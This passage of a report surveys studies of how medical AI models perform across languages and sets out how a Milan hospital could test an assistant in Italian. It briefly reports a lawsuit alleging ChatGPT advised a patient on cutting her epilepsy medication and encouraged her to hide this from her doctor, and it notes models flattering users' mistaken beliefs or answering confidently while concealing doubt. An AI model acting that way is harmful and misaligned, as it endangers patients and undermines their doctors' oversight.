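Saturation complicates comparisons between languages, because a model that gets nearly everything right in English can only do worse in another language on the few questions hard enough to cause trouble. *HealMed*'s results for the five proprietary models show how much this may matter.

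| Question set | Score in English | Average loss in seven languages | Loss in Zulu |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 94.4% | 1.0 | 9.3 |
| HEAD-QA | 93.6% | 1.0 | 10.9 |
| MedExpQA | 92.5% | 1.2 | 7.2 |
| MedNLI (pairs from hospital notes) | 89.6% | 3.6 | 9.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | 76.3% | 3.6 | 10.4 |
| BioNLI (pairs from research abstracts) | 75.5% | 4.8 | 8.9 |

In the seven languages other than Zulu, accuracy fell by only about one point on the three sets where these models score above 92% in English, and by 3.6 to 4.8 points on the other three. The statement pairs are a different kind of task, but MedQA and MMLU-Pro both consist of multiple-choice questions written in English, and the loss was more than three times as large on MMLU-Pro, the harder of the two. The share of wrong answers rose by about a sixth on both tests, from 5.6% to 6.6% on MedQA and from 23.7% to 27.3% on MMLU-Pro. Models with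 a one-point gap on a saturated test may therefore have a larger gap on harder questions, though these figures are rough because each set has only 75 questions.

Saturation hardly affects the result for Zulu, where the models lost 7 to 11 points on every set, because a saturated test can still reveal a large gap.

The gap between English and another language can also shrink because a newer model scores lower in English. GPT-5.4, from March 2026, scored 5.7 points lower in Zulu than in English, compared with 9.9 points lower for OpenAI's o4-mini, from April 2025. GPT-5.4 scored only one point higher than o4-mini in Zulu, and the other three points of the reduction in the gap came from its lower score in English.

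After Yang and colleagues trained small models on their translated questions, MedGemma 4B's gap between English and Zulu on HEAD-QA fell from 38 points to 21. Its Zulu score rose from 31.0% to 40.8%, but its English score fell from 69.4% to 61.4% and its Spanish score fell from 62.6% to 43.6%.

Some of the gains from this training also reflected better instruction-following. On the pairs from research abstracts, Qwen3-4B's accuracy in Wolof rose from 3.2% to 69.6%. Guessing between the two possible answers would score 50%, so before the training the model must rarely have answered in the required form.

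Newer models don't always have smaller accuracy gaps between English and other languages. Claude Sonnet 5, the most recent model in *HealMed*, lost the most accuracy in Zulu of the five proprietary models. A hospital considering an upgrade should therefore look at the new model's score in the hospital's language as well as the gap.

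## What the tests show about safety and reliability

Dangerous mistakes lower an accuracy score no more than other mistakes do, so a good score in the patient's language doesn't show whether a model is safe. It also doesn't show whether the model leaves out warnings, changes its answer when someone asks again, or sounds just as sure when it is wrong.

Dangerous mistakes can also be too rare to change an average score much. If a model confuses left and right on one scan out of 500, its accuracy falls by 0.2 percentage points, but that mistake could lead a surgeon to operate on the wrong kidney. *Safety and accuracy follow different scaling laws in clinical large language models* (2026) reports that errors with clinical consequences were concentrated in a small subset of questions.

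One response is to disqualify a system for certain failures, whatever its average score. Hussein (2026) proposes this for voice assistants in *Voice-first generative artificial intelligence in healthcare requires end-to-end patient-safety validation*, using a hypothetical case in which an assistant misses a warning sign from a Somali speaker recovering from surgery. Nobody has yet tested the proposal.

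### XLingEval: GPT-3.5 in four languages

For the XLingEval comparison in *Better to Ask in English*, Jin, Chandra and colleagues (2023) took 2,070 English health questions of the kind the public asks, partly from LiveQA and MedicationQA, and machine-translated them into Spanish, Chinese and Hindi. They measured consistency and what they called verifiability, as well as correctness. The models they tested are long obsolete.

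GPT-3.5 answered each question and then rated the correctness of its answer by comparing it with an expert's. The table totals these ratings across the three question sets.

| GPT-3.5's verdict on its own answer | English | Spanish | Chinese | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More complete and appropriate than the expert's | 1,857 | 1,651 | 1,599 | 1,124 |
| Less complete and appropriate | 119 | 237 | 242 | 586 |
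| Neither similar nor contradictory | 83 | 153 | 163 | 249 |
| Contradicts the expert's answer | 11 | 29 | 66 | 111 |

Spanish had only 11% fewer answers in the top row than English, but it had 29 contradictions compared with 11 in English. Hindi had ten times as many contradictions as English.

A model may not grade its own answers reliably, and an outside ophthalmologist quoted in Scientific American's *Chatbots Struggle to Answer Medical Questions in Widely Spoken Languages* wondered how well its verdicts would match those of people. Medical experts checked 103 verdicts in each language and agreed with about 94% in English, 95% in Spanish, 84% in Hindi and 78% in Chinese. Only one expert checked the Hindi verdicts. Because the experts rejected more than a fifth of the Chinese verdicts they checked, the count of 66 Chinese contradictions, about 3% of the answers, is very rough.

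To measure consistency, the team asked GPT-3.5 each question ten times and compared the answers. On LiveQA, the Hindi answers shared about half as many word pairs as the English ones, but a measure of similarity in meaning was only 3% lower, so most of the variation was in wording. This is only partly reassuring, because two answers that recommend different doses of the same drug would also get a high similarity score, and a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

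The verifiability test measured how well GPT-3.5 could judge whether a proposed answer to a question was correct. This matters when someone asks a chatbot to confirm what a neighbour said about a medicine. On the largest question set, the model's F1 score was 0.85 in English and Spanish, 0.73 in Chinese and 0.65 in Hindi. In the two smaller sets, the wrong answers were answers to other questions, which made them much easier to spot than plausible falsehoods.

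Newer models still have trouble with a harder version of this task. Most models did worse on the Chinese cases in *MedErrBench* after translation into English and Arabic, especially Arabic. The drop in English suggests that translation caused part of the difficulty, since few models are weaker in English than in Chinese.

### CLINIC: trustworthiness in 15 languages

*CLINIC* (Ghosh, Sridhar and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on a wider range of behaviour, using 28,800 items in 15 languages, not including Italian. It grouped the languages by the amount of available text. The higher-resource group has English, Chinese, Spanish, French, Arabic, Hindi, Japanese and Korean, the middle group has Russian, Vietnamese and Bengali, and the lower-resource group has Swahili, Hausa, Nepali and Somali.

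The questions come from patient information published by the US National Library of Medicine, which has professional translations, and from American drug documents. GPT-4o wrote the questions and healthcare professionals reviewed them. The 18 tasks cover five dimensions:

- **Truthfulness:** whether a model invents facts, gives in to a user's mistaken belief or admits that it doesn't know.
- **Robustness:** whether its answers hold up against misspellings, irrelevant details and unfamiliar drugs.
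- **Fairness:** whether it relies on stereotypes or ranks patients by wealth, nationality or other social traits.
- **Safety:** among other things, whether it is offensive or excessively cautious.
- **Privacy:** whether it reveals personal details from a patient's notes.

Ghosh and colleagues conclude that models did best in higher-resource languages, worse in the middle group and worst in lower-resource languages. Their results for DeepSeek-R1 fit this order on only one of these four tests.

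| DeepSeek-R1 | Higher-resource | Middle | Lower-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of answers after an irrelevant risk factor is added | 0.749 | 0.733 | 0.680 |
| Uses gender-neutral words to fill gaps in sentences | 44.8% | 52.7% | 21.5% |
| Refuses to rank patients by social group | 47.3% | 54.7% | 34.5% |
| Reveals private details (lower is better) | 73.5% | 74.7% | 72.6% |

The middle group's lead on gender may partly reflect grammar. A model gets credit for words such as "they", and Bengali pronouns don't indicate gender, so a model writing Bengali can seem neutral by default. The privacy result also needs careful interpretation, because the personal details were in the text the model had just received, and repeating a patient's phone number is harmful only if the person asking shouldn't have it. Leaks were common in every group, so language wasn't the main problem there.

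The clearest losses were in honesty, which Ghosh and colleagues measured by telling the models to say if they were unsure and counting how often they did so instead of giving a wrong answer. All the models did worst in lower-resource languages. DeepSeek-R1 and the small model Phi-4-mini both had a rate of 90.7% in the middle group of languages, but in the lower-resource group DeepSeek-R1 fell to 84.0% and Phi-4-mini to 24.5%. A hospital that tested Phi-4-mini only in Russian or Vietnamese would not have learned how often it gives a wrong answer in Somali or Nepali instead of saying it is unsure.

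The test of mistaken beliefs is less informative. A program scored whether each reply was closer to a correct answer or to one that flattered the user's belief. A score of zero meant it was equally close to both. No model averaged more than 0.09 in any group. Either all the models were nearly as likely to flatter as to correct, or the program couldn't distinguish between texts that give opposite advice on the same subject.

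### Diagnosis in five languages

*Language-dependent diagnostic safety of medical AI systems*, a 2026 preprint, comes closer to clinical work. It tested language models and models that also interpret images on four tasks in English, Chinese, Malay, Thai and Persian. The table gives the highest and lowest results it highlights.

| Task | Measure | Higher-resource | Lower-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
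| Answering questions in conversation | HealthBench score | 0.374 | 0.318 |
| Writing radiology reports | F1, averaged over findings | 0.294 | 0.215–0.242 |
| Diagnosing glaucoma | Accuracy | 50.7% | 32.7% |
| Predicting whether an intensive-care patient will need a breathing tube again | Share of the patient's measurements picked up | 100.0% | 48.5% |

The loss on HealthBench could partly come from the grading, since the original criteria are in English. The intensive-care result is harder to dismiss. A model that misses half of a patient's measurements may still give a prediction that reads as complete. In radiology, the team found a pattern consistent with models leaving out abnormalities, which is particularly dangerous because a report that doesn't mention a tumour looks like a report on a healthy patient.

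The glaucoma figures are poor in every language. If the models only had to choose between glaucoma and no glaucoma, random guessing would do about as well as the best result. The 18-point drop shows that the models were sensitive to language, but a clinic would have had no reason to use them even in English. One large model, Qwen3 VL 235B, declined less than the others, and its glaucoma results weren't consistently better in languages with more resources.

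A smaller study suggests that scoring only the final diagnosis can miss a loss of quality. In *Language-Specific Differences in Large Language Model Diagnostic Reasoning*, Magdziarz Ibrahim-El-Nur, Kaczmarek and colleagues (2026) gave six models 30 cases based on real patients in English and Polish. The answers in the two languages differed most in the quality of the list of possible diseases, the justification and the choice of examinations, and less in the diagnosis itself. The Brazilian case reports showed the opposite pattern, but the scores for choosing tests there were too low to show much difference. The Polish result may therefore be the better guide to planning, although 30 cases are still weak evidence.

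### Confidence that doesn't flag errors

Errors would matter less if a model were visibly unsure when it made them, because a doctor could then check the doubtful answers. The five-language team tested for this uncertainty using perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to the model that wrote it. The team treated low perplexity as high confidence.

To see whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, researchers use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. It has a simple meaning here:

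AUROC = share of all right–wrong pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence

If a model gives three right answers with confidences of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60 and two wrong ones with 0.85 and 0.70, there are six ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. The AUROC is the share of these pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counted as half. Here that happens in three of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.5, which is no better than tossing a coin, while a perfect warning signal would score 1.

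The team's results ranged from 0.41 to 0.66. At 0.66, the right answer had the higher confidence in about two out of three pairs, which would help a little. At 0.41, the wrong answer had the higher confidence in 59% of pairs, so a hospital that sent only low-confidence answers to a doctor would probably catch fewer errors than if it chose answers at random. The team also found that the models' uncertainty was mostly concentrated between 40% and 70% of the way through their written reasoning. A single score for the whole answer may hide this pattern.

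Patients can't see a model's perplexity, so they have to judge its confidence by its tone, which can also mislead. *Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning* (2026) describes a model that considered several readings of a Swahili question in its reasoning, then gave a confident answer without mentioning the doubt. The question wasn't medical, but a Swahili speaker asking about a drug would need to know if the model had guessed what the question meant.

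### The detour through English

The five-language team tried two remedies. The first was to have the model reason in English about a question in another language. The second, known as an English pivot, used a program to translate the question into English and then translate the model's English answer back into the original language. The team reports that the pivot consistently restored performance.

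This makes sense if models translate better than they reason in a language. In *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation*, Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero and colleagues (2026) had four leading models translate 22 medical documents from English into eight languages and found that quality held up in lower-resource ones such as Haitian Creole. But these were written documents, and a pivot also has to translate a patient's own account, with its slang and spelling mistakes, into English. An error there affects every later step.

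Translation can also discard useful information, as in the Iranian tetanus question, where the Persian wording was the only sign of which country's protocol applied. *MED-COREASONER* (2026) tries to avoid this loss by having a model reason in both English and the local language and then combine the two. The gain averaged 5% and was larger in lower-resource languages.

The five-language team also ran a prospective study, planned before the data were collected. Physicians reviewed 150 records from 50 dialogues and edited 148 of them (98.7%). On a scale of how much the physicians changed, records produced directly in Chinese scored 51.0%, those that went through English 50.7% and those that went through Thai 59.0%. Going through Thai was significantly worse than either alternative. Going through English brought no real benefit over working directly in Chinese, presumably because the system already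 worked about as well in Chinese as in English.

The physicians changed roughly half the content even without a detour through another language, so the 98.7% figure isn't evidence of a language gap. Some edits may have corrected dangerous mistakes, and others may have been stylistic. A fair comparison would have physicians edit both these records and ones written by colleagues, without knowing who wrote which. The result does show that these records needed review before being filed.

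### Hong Kong: the same questions in English and Chinese

*Large Language Model Chatbot Responses to Cancer Survivorship Questions in Hong Kong* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested four chatbots on 25 questions in both English and Chinese, as patients there may use either language. The questions came from local patient groups and were about life after cancer treatment, including recurrence, late side effects and work. A panel of four doctors and a nurse decided together whether each answer was safe. They also rated its usefulness from 1 to 5.

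| Chatbot | Unsafe in English | Unsafe in Chinese | Usefulness in English | Usefulness in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0 of 25 | 5 of 25 | 3.91 | 4.07 |
| HK Chat-0.6.2 | 6 of 25 | 1 of 25 | 3.70 | 4.03 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 4 of 25 | 2 of 25 | 3.61 | 3.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 of 25 | 0 of 25 | 3.99 | 4.21 |

DeepSeek's answers were more useful on average in Chinese than in English, but all five of its unsafe answers were in Chinese. Comparing only the usefulness averages would miss this safety problem. Overall, the chatbots gave more unsafe answers in English (12) than in Chinese (8). The questions were originally in Chinese, which may have helped the Chinese answers.

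The panel defined "unsafe" broadly, to include playing down urgent symptoms, changing a treatment without a doctor's approval, and offering a diagnosis without a disclaimer. In English, some unsafe answers recommended support services that weren't local, gave reassuring interpretations of a changing prostate cancer marker, or allowed some alcohol after treatment for stomach cancer. Unsafe answers in Chinese more often gave overly specific advice on follow-up scans, diabetes or antiviral drugs, or recommended supplements with uncertain safety. Four of DeepSeek's five unsafe answers went too far in managing a patient's condition. A blinded assessor outside the panel agreed with nearly all its safety verdicts, so the counts don't depend on the panel's judgment alone.

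The differences between languages depend on very few questions. An and colleagues compared the chatbots with each other within each language but didn't test whether any chatbot differed between languages. DeepSeek's answers to five questions received different verdicts in the two languages, and all five favoured English. If each was equally likely to favour either language, the probability that all five would favour the same one is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%. For HK Chat, the probability is between 6% and 13%, depending on whether its one unsafe Chinese answer was to a question that it also got wrong in English. These probabilities are low enough to be worth following up, but with four chatbots, finding one such pattern by chance wouldn't be very surprising.

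Each chatbot also answered each question only once per language, with web search available, so DeepSeek might have done better in Chinese if the test were repeated. Giving no unsafe answers to 25 questions isn't strong evidence of safety either, because a model that gives unsafe answers 5% of the time would give none in about 28% of such tests. The study supports the claim that safe performance in one language doesn't guarantee it in the other, but it doesn't support ranking the chatbots or concluding that DeepSeek is generally less safe in Chinese.

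The panel then gave Gemini detailed instructions to provide information without acting as a doctor and to send patients with urgent symptoms for help. With these instructions, Gemini's two unsafe English answers became safe, and its usefulness score rose to about 4.7 in both languages. The panel wrote the instructions after seeing the chatbots' mistakes on the same 25 questions, so the improvement on new questions would probably be smaller.

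### Small local models in Hausa

In northern Nigeria, a clinic with unreliable internet may have to run a small model on its own computer. In *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) tested five such models, with 4 to 9 billion parameters, and a Gemini model that runs on Google's servers. They wrote 12 questions about malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis in English and Hausa. In one, a tuberculosis patient feels well after two months and asks whether to stop treatment. The standard course lasts six months, and stopping early can produce drug-resistant disease.

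Two Hausa speakers scored the answers against Nigerian national guidelines. They gave 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for a partially correct one, 0 for a wrong or unintelligible one and −1 for a harmful one. The local models averaged 1.57 in English and −0.03 in Hausa, while Gemini averaged 2.00 in English and 1.75 in Hausa. Gabriel and colleagues conclude that the problem lies in the small models, not in Hausa or the medical questions.

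The evidence for Gemini is thinner than this suggests. Five local models each answered 12 questions in two languages, which accounts for 120 of the 128 answers. Only eight came from Gemini, because many of its calls failed. The published averages for each disease fit these totals if all eight were about tuberculosis. The local models would then average 1.60 in English and 0.05 in Hausa on tuberculosis, so the contrast with Gemini remains large. But there is no evidence of how Gemini would handle malaria or sickle cell disease in Hausa.

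Other work suggests that large models have problems in Hausa too. *CURE-Med* (2026) found that proprietary models often switched from Hausa to another language while their medical reasoning stayed moderately to highly accurate. Even when such an answer is correct, it is of little use to someone who reads only Hausa.

The local models failed in different ways. Gemma 2 9B did best, though its average score fell from 1.83 to 0.67. MedGemma 4B, which has medical training, returned nothing for most Hausa questions, and Llama 3.1 8B answered a substantial minority in Swahili, an unrelated language. An average score near zero can therefore mean missing answers, nonsense or dangerous advice. A missing answer leaves the patient without help, but a fluent, false answer is more likely to lead someone to stop taking tuberculosis drugs.

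The number of harmful answers depends on how harm is defined. By the original count, 5% of the local models' answers were harmful in English and 38% in Hausa. The two raters disagreed on 22 answers, mainly because one counted a useless reply to an emergency as harmful and the other didn't. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce and has a maximum of 1, was only 0.22. Gabriel and colleagues then decided to count useless replies as harmful only in emergencies, which lowered the Hausa figure to 25%, still well above the English one. Neither rater had clinical qualifications, and a doctor might have judged some of the partial answers differently.

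The large difference between Gemini and the small models resembles the results in *HealMed*, where open models lost far more accuracy in Zulu than proprietary models did. Gemini's better result is of little use to a clinic that can't rely on an internet connection.

### Safety tests in Japanese and Italian

JMedEthicBench (Liu, 2026) is a Japanese-language test meant to assess whether models follow Japanese medical ethics over a multi-turn conversation. It was developed because most existing safety tests are in English and use a single message.

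*AI Safety Lost in Translation* (2026) compared models in English and Italian on general safety questions, not specifically medical ones, and most did worse in Italian. Safety training in English alone sometimes failed to improve a model's behaviour in Italian and made some models worse. The hospital in Milan can't tell from these results how often a model would give an Italian patient dangerous advice, but it shouldn't assume that safety training in English will also work in Italian.

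### Test results and harm to patients

All these results concern answers that researchers collected and judged. Even the prospective study measured edits to records, not what happened to patients. A wrong answer causes injury only if someone believes it, acts on it and isn't corrected by a doctor, pharmacist or relative. Unsafe answers are a real risk, but their rate doesn't measure how often people are harmed.

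Doctors make mistakes too. In one comparison reported in ICT&Health's *12 most accurate AI models for medical questions*, the best model beat internists by more than 10 percentage points on patient safety. But chatbots can give unsafe answers even in English. An and colleagues cite a study in which doctors judged 5% to 13% of chatbots' answers to patients' questions unsafe. A person with no doctor nearby might be better off with an imperfect answer in Hausa than with none, or worse off if the answer replaced a trip to a clinic. None of the tests compared these outcomes.

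The parents of a 31-year-old Chinese engineer in Seattle sued OpenAI in a California court on October 27, 2026, the Chinese magazine 新周刊 reported in *“华人女工程师癫痫离世”背后* (2026). Their daughter had epilepsy and worried that her medication affected her speech and thinking before job interviews. They allege that ChatGPT advised her on reducing the dose, reassured her when she described symptoms and encouraged her to hide the plan from her doctor. She died in February. The medical examiner attributed her death to epilepsy, and the drug level in her body was about a fifth of the effective minimum.

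The court hasn't ruled on whether the advice contributed to her death, and the complaint concerns what ChatGPT advised, not a failure to understand her language. None of the multilingual studies documents a patient who was harmed because a model performed worse in the patient's language. To establish such a case, investigators would need the original conversation and would have to ask the same model the same questions in English, several times, to see whether the advice differed.

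## Testing a medical assistant before it is used in another language

A hospital in Milan that has to decide whether a medical assistant is fit for use in Italian will find few published figures to help. OpenAI and Anthropic report health scores as averages over all languages, and EU law doesn't explicitly require a test in the patients' language. The hospital would therefore have to run its own test or insist on one from the supplier.

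### Health scores without a language

More than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness, according to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026). The health section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports scores of 58.3 out of 100 on HealthBench and 64.7 on HealthBench Professional, a newer set of conversations with clinicians. Neither score has a breakdown by language.

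OpenAI could publish HealthBench scores by language, since 1,069 of the conversations are not in English. But if these were split evenly among only ten languages, each would have about 107 conversations, too few to detect a small gap in scores between languages.

The scoring rule would also need to change. OpenAI adjusts HealthBench scores for length, subtracting 2.99 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adding the same amount for every 500 below. Astra's answers average 1,760 characters. If an answer were 15% longer in Italian, it would score about 1.6 points lower than the English version for the same advice. A Chinese version of 600 characters would score about 7 points higher, because Chinese needs far fewer characters than English.

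Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has one section on healthcare and another on languages. Fable 5.1 scored 66.7% on HealthBench before adjustment for length, again with no breakdown. On Global MMLU, a translated version of MMLU, it averaged 94.0% across 42 languages. Anthropic acknowledges that "output quality varies by language", but an average can hide a serious weakness. If the model scored 94.5% in 41 languages and 73.5% in the other, the average would still be 94.0%.

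Global MMLU includes medical questions, so Anthropic could probably calculate medical accuracy in Italian from answers it already has. That would be a useful start, although the questions are translated and multiple-choice.

Google's safety results are similarly general. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (December 2025) gives a single figure for safety in multiple languages, which measures the change from the previous model on all kinds of content, not medical advice specifically. The company's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), on a newer model, assesses misuse risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. A hospital considering Gemini should ask Google for medical results in Italian.

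### What EU law requires

The EU's Medical Device Regulation applies to software that its manufacturer intends for a medical purpose, such as diagnosis or treatment. It usually doesn't cover a general chatbot that the developer doesn't market for such a purpose. Manufacturers of covered software must supply the instructions in the languages each member state chooses, but the regulation has no equivalent rule that the clinical evidence must come from use in those languages.

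The manufacturer must, however, show that the device performs as intended under normal conditions of use. If a company sells an assistant for conversations with Italian patients, those conditions include speaking Italian. The hospital can reasonably argue that English results alone aren't enough, but its argument would rely on an interpretation of a general duty.

The AI Act comes slightly closer to an explicit requirement. It treats AI medical devices as high-risk if an outside body has to assess them, which is the case for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. Developers of high-risk systems must use test data that reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting of the intended use, as far as the system's purpose requires. The Act doesn't list language here, though the setting of an Italian clinic arguably includes it. As of December 2026, these duties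 did not yet apply to medical devices. The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models don't require medical tests in each language.

A purchase contract can be more specific than either law. The hospital could require results from Italian-language tests of the exact version it is buying, and a new test whenever the supplier changes the model.

### A test in four parts

A sound test would need one set of questions on medical practice in Italy and another, asked in both Italian and English, to measure the difference in performance between the two languages. The sets need to be separate because questions about Italian practice may have no fair English equivalent.

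| Part | Material | What the hospital learns |
|---|---|---|
| Local medicine | New questions written in Italian by Italian doctors | Whether the assistant knows Italian guidelines, drugs and services |
| Language gap | The same questions in Italian and English | How much accuracy it loses in Italian |
| Open-ended answers | Patients' questions with localized rubrics | Whether its advice is complete, clear and usable |
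| Safety | Cases in which a bad answer could cause serious harm | How often it gives dangerous advice |

Doctors should write the local questions from current guidelines and keep them offline, so that developers can't train on them. The *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025), for example, lists training data that include 9,275 questions from MedQA, 182,806 from MedMCQA and 434 from the Spanish exam used in MedExpQA. To judge whether a score on the new questions is good enough, the hospital could have a few of its own doctors answer them under the same conditions.

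To measure the language gap, half of the matched questions should be written originally in Italian and half in English, since models tend to do better on the original text than on a translation. Bilingual doctors should check every translation and remove questions whose correct answers differ between the two countries. The hospital should also test with the product's real instructions and settings, because a model may answer Italian questions better when its instructions are in English rather than Italian.

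The open-ended questions should be worded the way patients would ask them. Forum posts such as those in IMB show how Italians describe symptoms, but the test needs new examples with misspellings, dialect words and missing details. A model could draft localized grading criteria for physicians to accept, rewrite or delete, as in JHealthBench-L.

Italian-speaking doctors should then grade the answers without knowing which system wrote them. Two doctors should grade each safety case independently, using a definition of "unsafe" agreed in advance, because disagreement about that word considerably changed the Hausa results. A model grader would save time, but doctors should first check that it is equally strict in both languages.

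### How many matched questions are enough

The number of questions depends on how often the assistant gets a question right in one language and wrong in the other. Questions with the same result in both languages tell the hospital nothing about which language is better. The approximate number of pairs is:

n = [1.96 × √d + 0.84 × √(d − g²)]² ÷ g²

Here *g* is the gap the hospital wants to detect and *d* is the share of pairs with different results. The number 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a gap of size *g*.

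Suppose the assistant gets 10% of questions right only in English and 5% right only in Italian. The results then differ for 15% of pairs, and the gap is 5 points:

n = [1.96 × √0.15 + 0.84 × √(0.15 − 0.05²)]² ÷ 0.05² ≈ 470

| Gap to detect | Results differ for 10% of pairs | Results differ for 15% of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | about 310 pairs | about 470 pairs |
| 2 points | about 1,960 pairs | about 2,940 pairs |

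The hospital can estimate *d* from a small pilot. If the assistant often changes its answers between runs, *d* will be higher, and the test will need more questions or several runs of each. By the same formula, if 15% of results differed, a hospital using 75 pairs, the size of *HealMed*'s exam sets, could reliably detect only gaps of about 12 points or more.

Using the same questions in both languages saves a lot of work. With different questions in each language, the hospital would need about 900 in English and another 900 in Italian to detect a drop in accuracy from 85% to 80%.

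A test that finds no significant gap doesn't prove there is no gap. With 470 pairs, the assistant might get 40 right only in English and 30 right only in Italian. The measured gap would be 2.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1.4 to 5.6. This is compatible with no gap, but also with a gap of more than 5 points.

The hospital should therefore decide before the test how large a gap it would accept, then check whether the whole confidence interval lies below that limit. If the assistant were in fact equally accurate in both languages and results differed for 15% of pairs, 470 pairs would give about an 80% chance of ruling out a gap of 5 points.

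### How many safety cases are enough

If doctors find no unsafe answers in 300 cases, the true rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, the chance of seeing none in 300 independent cases is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. An assistant that answers 10,000 similar questions a year could then give around 100 unsafe answers. The usual shortcut for estimating the highest plausible rate is to divide 3 by the number of cases, so ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without an unsafe answer.

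One unsafe answer in 300 raises the upper limit to about 1.6%. Comparing two languages takes many more cases. If 1% of answers were unsafe in English and 2% in Italian, and no case received an unsafe answer in both languages, the hospital would need about 2,350 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Few hospitals could pay doctors to grade that many answers. It would be more realistic to concentrate on situations where mistakes are most dangerous, such as chest pain, drug doses in children, pregnancy and suicidal thoughts. The resulting rate would apply only to those situations, not to everyday questions, but the doctors would see more of the dangerous mistakes. The hospital could reject the product over some of these mistakes, such as telling a patient with signs of a heart attack to wait.

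Doctors could then run a trial period in which they review every answer before patients see it. This would add test cases while limiting the harm from any mistake that did not show up in the first test.

### The model is only part of the product

The assistant a hospital buys comes with instructions, tools and sources of information that can change the results as much as the choice of model. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 on HealthBench Professional by itself and 59.0 in ChatGPT for Clinicians, according to *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* in Becker's Physician Leadership. Physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7. OpenAI built the benchmark and ran the test, and there are no figures for Italian for either the 11-point improvement or the lead over physicians.

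Extra components can also add errors. Suppose an assistant translates an Italian question into English, searches for a document, writes an answer in English and translates it back. Each translation preserves the essential meaning 98% of the time, the search finds the right document 90% of the time, and the model then answers correctly 95% of the time. If any failure ruins the answer and failures are independent, the assistant succeeds about 82% of the time (0.98 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.98).

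In English, with no translation and a search that works 95% of the time, the figure is 0.95 × 0.95, or 90%. The 8-point gap comes entirely from translation and search, and testing the model alone would not reveal it.

### Searching English documents in other languages

Document search that works well in English can fail badly in other languages. In *MMed-Bench-IR*, Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026) built three tests of medical search covering six languages. For the test closest to what a medical assistant does, they used a translation program to put 340 English biomedical questions into Spanish, French, Russian, Japanese and Chinese. Ten search systems then looked for evidence in a collection of 80,049 English passages.

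The team measured the results with nDCG@10, which is higher when relevant passages appear nearer the top of a system's first ten results. In its simplest form, a relevant passage in position *i* adds 1 ÷ log₂(*i* + 1) to a total, which is then divided by the best possible total to give a score from 0 to 1. If there are two relevant passages, a system that ranks them first and third scores 0.92, while one that ranks them fourth and ninth scores 0.45.

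| Search system | English | Spanish | French | Russian | Japanese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.518 | 0.082 | 0.122 | 0.110 | 0.063 | 0.036 |
| SapBERT | 0.818 | 0.452 | 0.501 | 0.113 | 0.056 | 0.095 |
| BGE-M3 | 0.855 | 0.836 | 0.823 | 0.798 | 0.679 | 0.620 |
| BGE-M3 with reranker | 0.895 | 0.876 | 0.876 | 0.860 | 0.772 | 0.715 |

BM25 looks for matching words, so it was bound to perform poorly when the questions were in Spanish and the passages in English. SapBERT and BGE-M3 compare meanings instead. SapBERT specializes in English medical terms, while BGE-M3 is a general system for more than 100 languages. The reranker, a second program, reprocesses the top 30 results and puts them in a better order.

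A developer might prefer SapBERT for its medical specialization, since it scored only 0.037 below BGE-M3 in English. In Russian, the gap was 0.685. Lee and colleagues' summary highlights the fall from 0.818 in English to 0.056 in Japanese. This is therefore a reason to be cautious about search systems built for English, not evidence that medical search in Japanese is impossible.

Some of the drop in performance in Japanese and Chinese comes from poor translations of the questions. Claude Opus 4.7 audited 50 questions per language and rated 80% of the Japanese and 78% of the Chinese translations acceptable, compared with all of the Spanish ones. BGE-M3 did far better than SapBERT with the same questions, so poor translations can't explain SapBERT's very large drop.

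The benchmark doesn't include Italian. The small losses in Spanish and French suggest that a good multilingual system would also handle Italian well, but the hospital can check this with a small test. It could write about 100 Italian questions, have doctors mark the passage that answers each one, and count how often the product finds it. If the product searches Italian guidelines instead of English articles, the test should use those guidelines. A system that matches Italian questions to English research well can still return an American recommendation when an Italian one exists.

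In another of the three tests, which used English and Chinese medical terms, systems had to find other names for the same concept. For concepts that are clinically close but distinct, even the best system put a correct name first less than half the time. A system that confused type 1 with type 2 diabetes at this stage could give the model the wrong document. Scores were even lower, about 3%, for concepts that should have been easier to tell apart. Lee and colleagues regard this as an unsolved challenge, but a flaw in how they built those questions seems at least as likely an explanation.

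### Reasoning in Italian and English together

The way an assistant combines languages also needs testing. Med-CoReasoner, the two-language system described in *MED-COREASONER*, handles an Italian question in five steps:

1. A model translates the question into English.
2. It reasons about the English and Italian versions separately.
3. It reduces each line of reasoning to a list of medical concepts, such as "severe frostbite" and "dry gangrene".
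4. It starts from the English list and adds Italian concepts that are sufficiently similar to an English one.
5. It searches the MSD Manuals, a medical reference work, in both languages and writes an answer in Italian.

The fourth step adds an Italian concept to the list only if it resembles something in the English reasoning, so the list could omit a local rule with no English counterpart. The final answer might still include the rule if the search found it.

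The team tested the system on medical questions from Global MMLU and on harder health questions from MMLU-ProX, a multilingual version of MMLU-Pro. The table shows accuracy in Italian and Swahili with and without the system.

| Model | Language | Global MMLU, alone | Global MMLU, with system | MMLU-ProX, alone | MMLU-ProX, with system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Italian | 85.8% | 89.2% | 74.2% | 78.3% |
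| GPT-5.1 | Swahili | 79.2% | 87.6% | 67.9% | 76.0% |
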